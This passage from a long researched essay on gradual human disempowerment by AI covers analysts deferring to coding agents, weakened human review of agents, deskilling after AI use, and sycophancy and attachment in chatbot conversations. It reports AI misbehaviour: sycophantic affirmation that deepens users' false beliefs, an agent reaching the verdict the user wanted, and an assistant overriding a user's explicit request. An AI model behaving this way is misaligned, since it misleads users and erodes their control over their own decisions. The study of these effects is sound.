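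The trial is a reason to read the 70% cautiously. The four analytical decisions were all about which approach to take, so they count as planning under Anthropic's definition, yet a coin flip settled most of them. If an agent recommends a method and the analyst types "yes, do that", a classifier given only the conversation could credit the decision to her. The conversation also doesn't show what she would have chosen if the agent had recommended something else. The line between planning and execution isn't always clear either, since the weight each farm gets may be set in one line of code and still determine what the board hears.

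Most sessions, however, are unlike the trial. More than half consist of writing, fixing or testing code, and someone who wants a broken login page fixed has usually made the main decision before she opens the program. Analysis and writing, which are closer to what the trial's participants did, grew from about a tenth of sessions at the start of the period to about a fifth by the end.

### If many teams use the same agent

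A popular agent can favour the same options in thousands of offices, far more than a persuasive colleague could influence. According to KIberblick, the agent in the trial picked the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no instructions to take a particular side.

If analysts working alone split evenly and independently on each of the four analytical decisions, two teams would make the same four choices one time in 16. If both teams instead used an agent with the same preferences and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76), and on all four about a third of the time (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33). People normally trust a result more when separate teams reach it, but here much of the agreement would come from the agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, and of AI safety reviews that are less independent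 than they look.

Agents working alone seem to vary more than this suggests. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each complete 20 separate analyses of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 research teams studied the same question with the same data and produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The table compares the agents with 20 of those teams.

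| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimates per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Estimates with no clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Estimates in which immigration clearly lowers support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Estimates in which it clearly raises support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. Both produced estimates broadly similar to the humans'. But there were signs of narrowing. Almost a fifth of the human estimates showed immigration raising support, while Claude Code's hardly ever did. When asked to combine several survey questions into one scale, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, apparently because they combined a more uniform set of questions.

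This is compatible with the 91%. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every version that the agents ran, whereas each decision in the trial allowed only one choice. An agent can try 50 versions of an analysis and still put forward the same one every time, and the board sees only that one. Their agents also worked without people, so the study can't show how much variety remains when an analyst has to pick one version.

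Variety among human researchers isn't always worth protecting, either. A reanalysis of the earlier project found that researchers' prior views on immigration were associated with the methods they chose and the conclusions they reported. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to adopt an anti-immigration researcher's views, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed the same. The agents were easier to sway when interpreting results. When explicitly told to look for support for the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. The user's wishes settled the conclusion because the agent left out the rule it would otherwise have used to turn estimates into a verdict.

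### Why a human reviewer may not help

The common safeguard is to have a person review what the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents undermines this review. The user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. The agent asks for permission so often that she starts approving requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. It also produces plans, commands and text faster than she can follow, and she may have no practical way to find out why it changed course.

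People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The agent also tends to answer before the user has formed an opinion, so her thinking starts from its suggestion. Over time she may lose some of the skill that reviewing requires. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI developers train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

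They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from developers' own accounts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness across the field, where most work is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The coin-flip trial supports the point about the agent answering first, but it did not test having participants always answer first.

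The trial is more worrying than the paper in one respect, because fatigue is unlikely to explain what happened to competent people who made five decisions in about an hour. A more alert reviewer might catch a deleted file or an invented figure, but being alert wouldn't help her notice that she was adopting the agent's preference, because the agent argued honestly for a sound option. Permission requests don't help much either. A reviewer who is asked to approve a script isn't asked whether every farm should count equally, even if the script settles that question.

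### Possible remedies

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents either ask for the user's view before giving their own or make the strongest case for each option. Nobody appears to have tested either proposal on decisions with several defensible answers.

Asking first has some indirect support. People who decide before seeing an AI's answer rely on it less when it is wrong, at least on problems with a correct answer. In the trial, most people who had taken a side against the agent still ended up with its option (60%, compared with 86% across all the analytical decisions). The people who took a side probably had firmer views to begin with, so the difference may not all come from committing early.

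An agent that argues both sides would at least tell the analyst that she has a choice. But the agent would still decide which options to mention, and someone with no opinion might take whichever came first. Researchers could test for this order effect with the coin-flip method, by randomizing the order of the arguments. If people's choices followed the order, arguing both sides would have failed as a remedy.

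Users can also act on their own. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick advises people to write down their own inclination before they prompt the agent, and to record which alternatives they examined themselves. These habits take little time, but an analyst who doesn't realize that weighting is a choice won't write down a view on it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. For judgment calls, a pause would have to come when the agent chooses a measure, not just when it wants to run a command.

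Researchers have tested clearer instructions, but only on agents. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical data under descriptions that either fitted or contradicted what they would expect. Their conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between the two descriptions. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. Clearer instructions therefore reduced the agents' discretion but left much of it.

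Agents also make a more thorough check practical. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that researchers can replay an agent's choice of analysis, which they can't do with a person's. Any changes the analyst makes along the way add a layer of selection that nobody can replay. But she could have the agent run all 16 combinations of the four analytical decisions and give the board every result, so the board could decide what it had meant by productivity. With the invented numbers above, five results would clear the threshold comfortably, five would fall well short and six would be close to it.

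## Do people lose the skills they hand over?

An agent can run all 16 versions of an analysis, but this helps the board only if somebody involved can tell a good method from a bad one. The argument about a gradual loss of agency depends on the assumption that such abilities weaken with disuse, as the invented translator's did. Studies of real people have had more mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

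Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* applies its title to beginners who never become good at a task. People can also do worse briefly after a tool disappears, even though they still have the ability. A driver whose satnav dies halfway may miss a turn because she wasn't paying attention, but find her way well without it the next day.

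| What may happen | A study that can detect it |
| --- | --- |
| People lose a skill they had | Test the same people without the tool before they adopt it and again long afterwards, and compare them with people who never adopted it |
| Beginners never acquire the skill | Give the tool to a random half of the beginners, then test everyone without it, preferably months later |
| People do worse only just after losing the tool | Test them straight after taking the tool away and again days later, to see whether the gap closes |

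*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the easiest form of deskilling to spot and repair. Earlier test results show what the person could once do, and she can go back to practising. A beginner has no earlier results to compare with.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at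 least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the centres got busier at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested the extra workload as a possible cause of the decline. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for how rushed the doctors were.

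Two other figures from the study make a simple loss of skill less likely. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. Either their own contribution had fallen by more than the AI could make up, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Doctors also still did 47% of the examinations in the later period without AI. With an average of 27.6 years' experience, they would probably not lose a skill in three months while practising it on almost half their patients. They may have become less attentive, which is one of the explanations Budzyń and colleagues suggest. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse.

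*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
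| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, but a moderate loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice at colonoscopies by the last period, and what they learned could hide a loss.

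The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the harm may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI and may never have relied on it. Better evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned some centres to AI and tested all the doctors without it a year later.

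### Beginners

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards (*p* = 0.010). They weren't significantly faster at the tasks either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

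The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more by solving these errors. Most participants had at least seven years' experience, but the unassisted group did better on average at every level of experience.

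The study covers about an hour with one library, Trio, and participants earned a flat $150 whether or not they learned anything. A programmer who needed Trio for her job might have gone back and studied it. Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, though the result isn't good publicity for its coding tools.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. This relative fall disappeared in supervised tests, where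 students couldn't easily use AI.

College students also remembered less. On supervised questions about earlier material, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, that drop would leave about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum or the students would probably not make the same kind of problem harder under supervision and easier without it.

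The size of the memory effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The records also don't show which students used AI. Four of the five authors work at McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

### Just after the tool disappears

Several widely cited results cover only the first few minutes without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then tried three more alone. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for the others. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group skipped more questions (8% compared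 with 1%).

A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while many in the other group had copied answers and then lost the assistant without warning. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to make an effort. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

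*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani et al., 2026) reports a longer study, in which people's accuracy on new questions just after using AI declined over four weeks. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline just as well as AI use.

In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest neural connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. This suggests that they did less of the thinking while ChatGPT was helping, not that they had become worse writers. The last session was a better test of skill because ChatGPT users had to write without it. They remained less engaged, but only 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*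 (2026) notes. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the analysis of the brain recordings and finds inconsistencies in the reported results. The study is therefore poor evidence of lasting harm.

People don't always do worse when AI is taken away. In a randomized experiment described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, people did a task with or without AI, then immediately answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI for the task did no worse on the questions, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But since the questions were about the same problem, people who had used AI may just have remembered what it told them.

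Researchers used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment with 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT was about four months old then, so few programmers could have lost much skill from using it.

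### How people use it

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the assisted programmers and sorted them by how they used the AI.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
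| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task, and they scored far higher. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. The groups were tiny, and the people who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn.

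Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the people who had used AI for fractions. Those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that learning was more closely related to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked the AI.

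A randomized trial in schools gives better evidence that the type of help matters. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students and gave some of them unrestricted GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without GPT-4. Other students used a version that guided them without giving away the answer, and they did not do worse in the exam.

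Some AI tutors improve learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard students learned about twice as much physics from a specially built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. In 11 Ghanaian schools, two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

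Results in ordinary schools are less impressive. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools with Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Students who used it alongside the Khan Academy practice site gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in mathematics, roughly what the site achieves without AI. They hardly used the tutor. The median student messaged it in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

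Many people use AI eagerly when it gives them answers, and some then learn less, but they may ignore it when it makes them think. This makes it harder to prevent deskilling through better design. Building the tutor into the exercises may help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) got their most encouraging results on a later test when they made AI part of practice that required students to master each type of exercise, but the gains were only marginally significant.

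### Which skills people need to stay in charge

Few sailors can still find their position from the stars now that they have GPS, but losing that skill has probably reduced their agency only a little. A sailor still chooses where to go, and she can check the GPS without knowing how to navigate by the stars. If it shows her boat in the middle of a town, for example, she can see that it is wrong.

An analyst who accepts an AI agent's choice of measure, such as harvest per hectare, can't tell from the result whether it was the right one. She needs to understand the methods to question that choice. If she loses that understanding, she still has the right to overrule the agent but no good grounds for doing so in any particular case.

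In many jobs, people learn to judge work by doing it, as the programmers who struggled with their own errors seem to have done. Judging and doing are still different skills, and a film critic doesn't need to know how to direct. Judgment may also fade sooner than physical skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a simulator study by Casner and colleagues in which airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand.

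Not everyone needs every skill. Airline passengers can't fly a plane, so they depend on pilots and inspectors. The same could work for AI, as long as enough people can judge its output and have the power to act on what they find.

An organization might still let such people's skills decline, even if it plans ahead. Gan and Gan model a firm whose staff and an automated checker both look for errors. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the firm pays for less practice. In their numerical example, a firm with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first breaks down. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%.

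The better checker can still be the right choice. If errors arrive at a steady rate and the firm never gets better at catching them during a breakdown, it would still catch more errors overall with the better checker, as long as that checker worked more than about 81% of the time. The better checker looks like a much worse choice if errors cluster during breakdowns, as they would if an attacker disabled the checker first, or if a single missed error could be a disaster. It also looks worse if it can fail without anyone noticing, because people then wouldn't know to take over.

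### Where future reviewers come from

Most of today's reviewers learned their trade before AI could do it, so the effect of AI on juniors may not show for years. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that when AI drafts messages and generates ideas, junior staff lose the work that would have developed their judgment. A firm may not notice this loss until it faces a new kind of problem that nobody there has the experience to handle.

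Checking AI's work may not replace the experience of doing the work. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes how many translators went from writing translations to correcting machine drafts, and then had less to correct as the machines improved. It predicts the same for freelance programmers. Someone who spends years making small corrections may lose their old skills without learning new ones.

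These are arguments rather than measurements of how today's juniors turn out. AI could also help juniors by explaining things a busy senior colleague wouldn't. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and showed no clear loss of skill afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better work later, though the study included only six doctors.

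If juniors do stop learning, a firm can't fix the problem quickly. Suppose a hospital needs 10 people who can check scans without AI, loses 10% of them each year and takes four years to train a replacement. By Gan and Gan's reasoning, it needs to start training while it still has about 14 such people (10 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 13.7), or it will run short before the first trainees are ready.

### What aviation has learned about practice

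Airlines have faced this problem for decades. In 2013, after a rise in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on normal flights. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and could not easily find out how often they did it.

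Recent practice seems to matter. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, those who had flown more recently did better on a manual landing approach in a simulator, and recent flying predicted performance more strongly than total experience did. This correlation doesn't prove that extra practice would help the other pilots, but it suggests that long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

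Some rules set a minimum amount of practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. They also take an operating test every year and rehearse rare emergencies, sometimes on a simulator. The EU's AI Act requires competent human overseers for high-risk systems but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't specify how they should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

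The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they already had regular days without AI, which would be the obvious equivalent for other professions. If they had become less attentive, more unaided work might not have helped, but feedback on how well they were doing without AI might have. In one experiment on learning with AI, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that made people think about when to ask for help brought their unaided scores close to, but not above, those of people who had never used AI.

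In Gan and Gan's illustration, the firm with the best checker pays about 15% more to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during a breakdown. A cheaper stopgap is to have reviewers flag more doubtful cases. If false alarms rise from 5% to 20% as a result, reviewers catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. This takes no extra training, but someone has to deal with the false alarms.

A hospital could also borrow the annual operating test. Every few months, its radiologists could read a set of old scans without AI, including some with tumours that doctors had missed at the time. This would show whether the radiologists could still do the job, without putting patients at risk.

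## What happens when people bring relationships and personal decisions to an AI?

An AI could sway a woman's decision about whether to leave her husband without making a mistake that anyone else could point to, because the decision depends on her values as well as the facts. Nobody can test her judgment the way a hospital can test its radiologists, using old scans for which doctors eventually found out whether there was a tumour.

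*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Four percent did so daily, which would be about two million people nationwide. Most users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

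People also act on the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes and then reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But in another experiment the paper describes, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

### Distorted beliefs, borrowed judgments and scripted actions

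Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied all three forms of situational disempowerment: false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments and actions against one's own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. After talking to an AI, she might believe the forest is only scrubland. She might know it is a forest but adopt the view that jobs should come first, although that isn't what matters to her. Or she might want to save the forest but, being short of time, submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express her view.

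This differs from losing a skill, because she could still write her own comment next time. The definition is also so broad that a newspaper disempowers its readers a little if it misreports the size of the forest.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Every doctor could disempower her patients, because she controls their prescriptions and knows more about their illnesses, but she does no harm if she acts as they would want. The researchers also looked within each conversation for signs that harm had occurred.

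| Form | A conversation with potential for harm | Signs of actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a man's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him | 0.048% of conversations, in which users adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them |
| Delegated value judgments | A woman asks "am I wrong?" and the AI pronounces her partner toxic | None found |
| Delegated actions | The AI writes a man's messages to a date, with instructions on how long to wait before sending them | 0.018% of conversations, typically because users regretted a message they had sent |

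Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### What a week of conversations contained

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer. But these averages include programming, which made up about 40% of use. Moderate or severe potential of some form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

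The 8% includes some fairly ordinary behaviour. A conversation can count as moderate if the user keeps asking "what should I do?" about a significant decision, or asks whether she is a good person. People ask their friends such questions too, and the study does not compare the AI's replies with those of friends.

Signs of actual harm appeared in roughly 720 conversations with distorted beliefs and 270 with distorted actions. These figures probably leave out many cases, since someone who regrets a decision months later has little reason to tell the chatbot. But figures this low are also sensitive to occasional misclassification.

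In the conversations about beliefs, the AI tended to agree emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user came back with a larger suspicion. The AI seldom invented anything itself. Some people came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

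People who had handed over an action to the AI were more likely to realize that something had gone wrong. They had sent AI-drafted messages to partners, former partners and relatives, and some regretted it at once. These users were sorry that they had been too harsh, but they also felt that the words had not been theirs, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". People also regret messages they write themselves, and the study can't show whether AI drafts lead to more regret.

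*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment on a more extreme case, in which the assistant changed what the user had asked for. Users asked for a cancellation letter, but the assistant wrote a suspension letter because of what they had written earlier. Three-quarters of the people who got this letter sent it. Most senders seem to have come to agree with the change, since only 11 of them still said they wanted to cancel, but those 11 carried out a decision they had not made. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed their instructions.

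Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

The cause of the rise is unknown, but it doesn't look like a simple effect of the new models, because the rise continued over several months. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if models fail at fewer basic tasks, fewer people will complain about those failures, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the personal topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

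### When the AI takes the user's side

The emphatic agreement in these conversations is a form of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. For one test, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. This selection exaggerates how strict people are in general, but the test still shows that the models approved of much behaviour that most readers had not.

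Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose AI endorsed them rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. After sycophantic advice, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice. Whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference to their judgments.

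Some of the 800 people were presumably in the right, and in their case not apologizing did no harm. There was also no group that talked to a neutral AI, so the difference could have arisen because agreement made people more stubborn or because criticism made them more apologetic.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the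 AI that pushed back. If so, an AI that disagrees could do people some good, and a neutral one might not do much better than a sycophantic one.

Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study divided 1,364 people among three kinds of AI and a group with no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI, but they didn't spend less time with others.

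This is a small difference on a measure that the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance. It seems to come from participants comparing the AI with the people in their lives. Participants who used the neutral AI felt clearly better understood by those people than by the AI, but this gap had almost closed among participants who used the sycophantic AI.

### Why approval rewards flattery

Companies train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, and a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices. Companies then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people slightly prefer flattery, this process can magnify that preference.

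Suppose an assistant flatters the user in half of its answers. In each round of training, it writes two answers to every question and learns to answer more like the one raters choose. When one answer is flattering and the other frank, raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. If the share of flattering answers is *q* before a round, it is *q* + 0.2*q*(1 − *q*) after it. Even though the raters' preference stays at 60%, the share of flattering answers rises to 55% after one round and about 89% after ten.

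Real people also tend to favor sycophantic answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated these answers about 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the adviser that gave them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They chose it mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, rather than for better advice.

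In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got higher approval than average, as did those in which users had adopted a false belief. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone with a false belief doesn't realize it is false. Ratings can therefore help correct only the harm that people notice before they rate the conversation.

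Collecting ratings early may also reward dependence. Kirk and colleagues compared AI that sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest, with AI that kept its distance. People rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale after one conversation, but only 4 points more after twenty. A developer who collects ratings from single conversations would see the 11-point advantage and miss most of its decline.

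Training on preferences doesn't have to produce flattery, though. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones, then had a preference model choose among them. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Its choices barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so it neither favored them on balance nor did much to prevent them.

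### Loneliness and attachment in randomized trials

Some people want advice from an AI, and others want company. Researchers have asked whether this company relieves loneliness or replaces friends.

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became less lonely and also socialized less. Both changes were tiny, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain them.

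People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't show that the extra use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis accounted for how lonely they were at the start, but someone whose month went badly might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more.

The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. This suggests that people can become attached to an AI without confiding in it.

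Kirk and colleagues' trial gives better evidence about the effects of the AI's own behaviour, because it varied that behaviour at random. The 2,028 participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks to one of several versions of an open model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. The warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the AI's warmth had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection.

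People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions of the AI. Their sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and they were more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect, while the warmest put some people off. Typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

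Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. That is about what random drift in people's ratings would produce, since wanting and liking can each go up or down, which gives four equally likely patterns. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to relationship-seeking AI instead of the distant kind, one more showed the dependency pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, one more in every 11 did. Nobody diagnosed these people with a disorder, and four weeks is too short to know whether the pattern lasts.

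A smaller trial, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it does show that a daily habit isn't by itself a sign of harmful attachment.

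### Lonely people and heavy users

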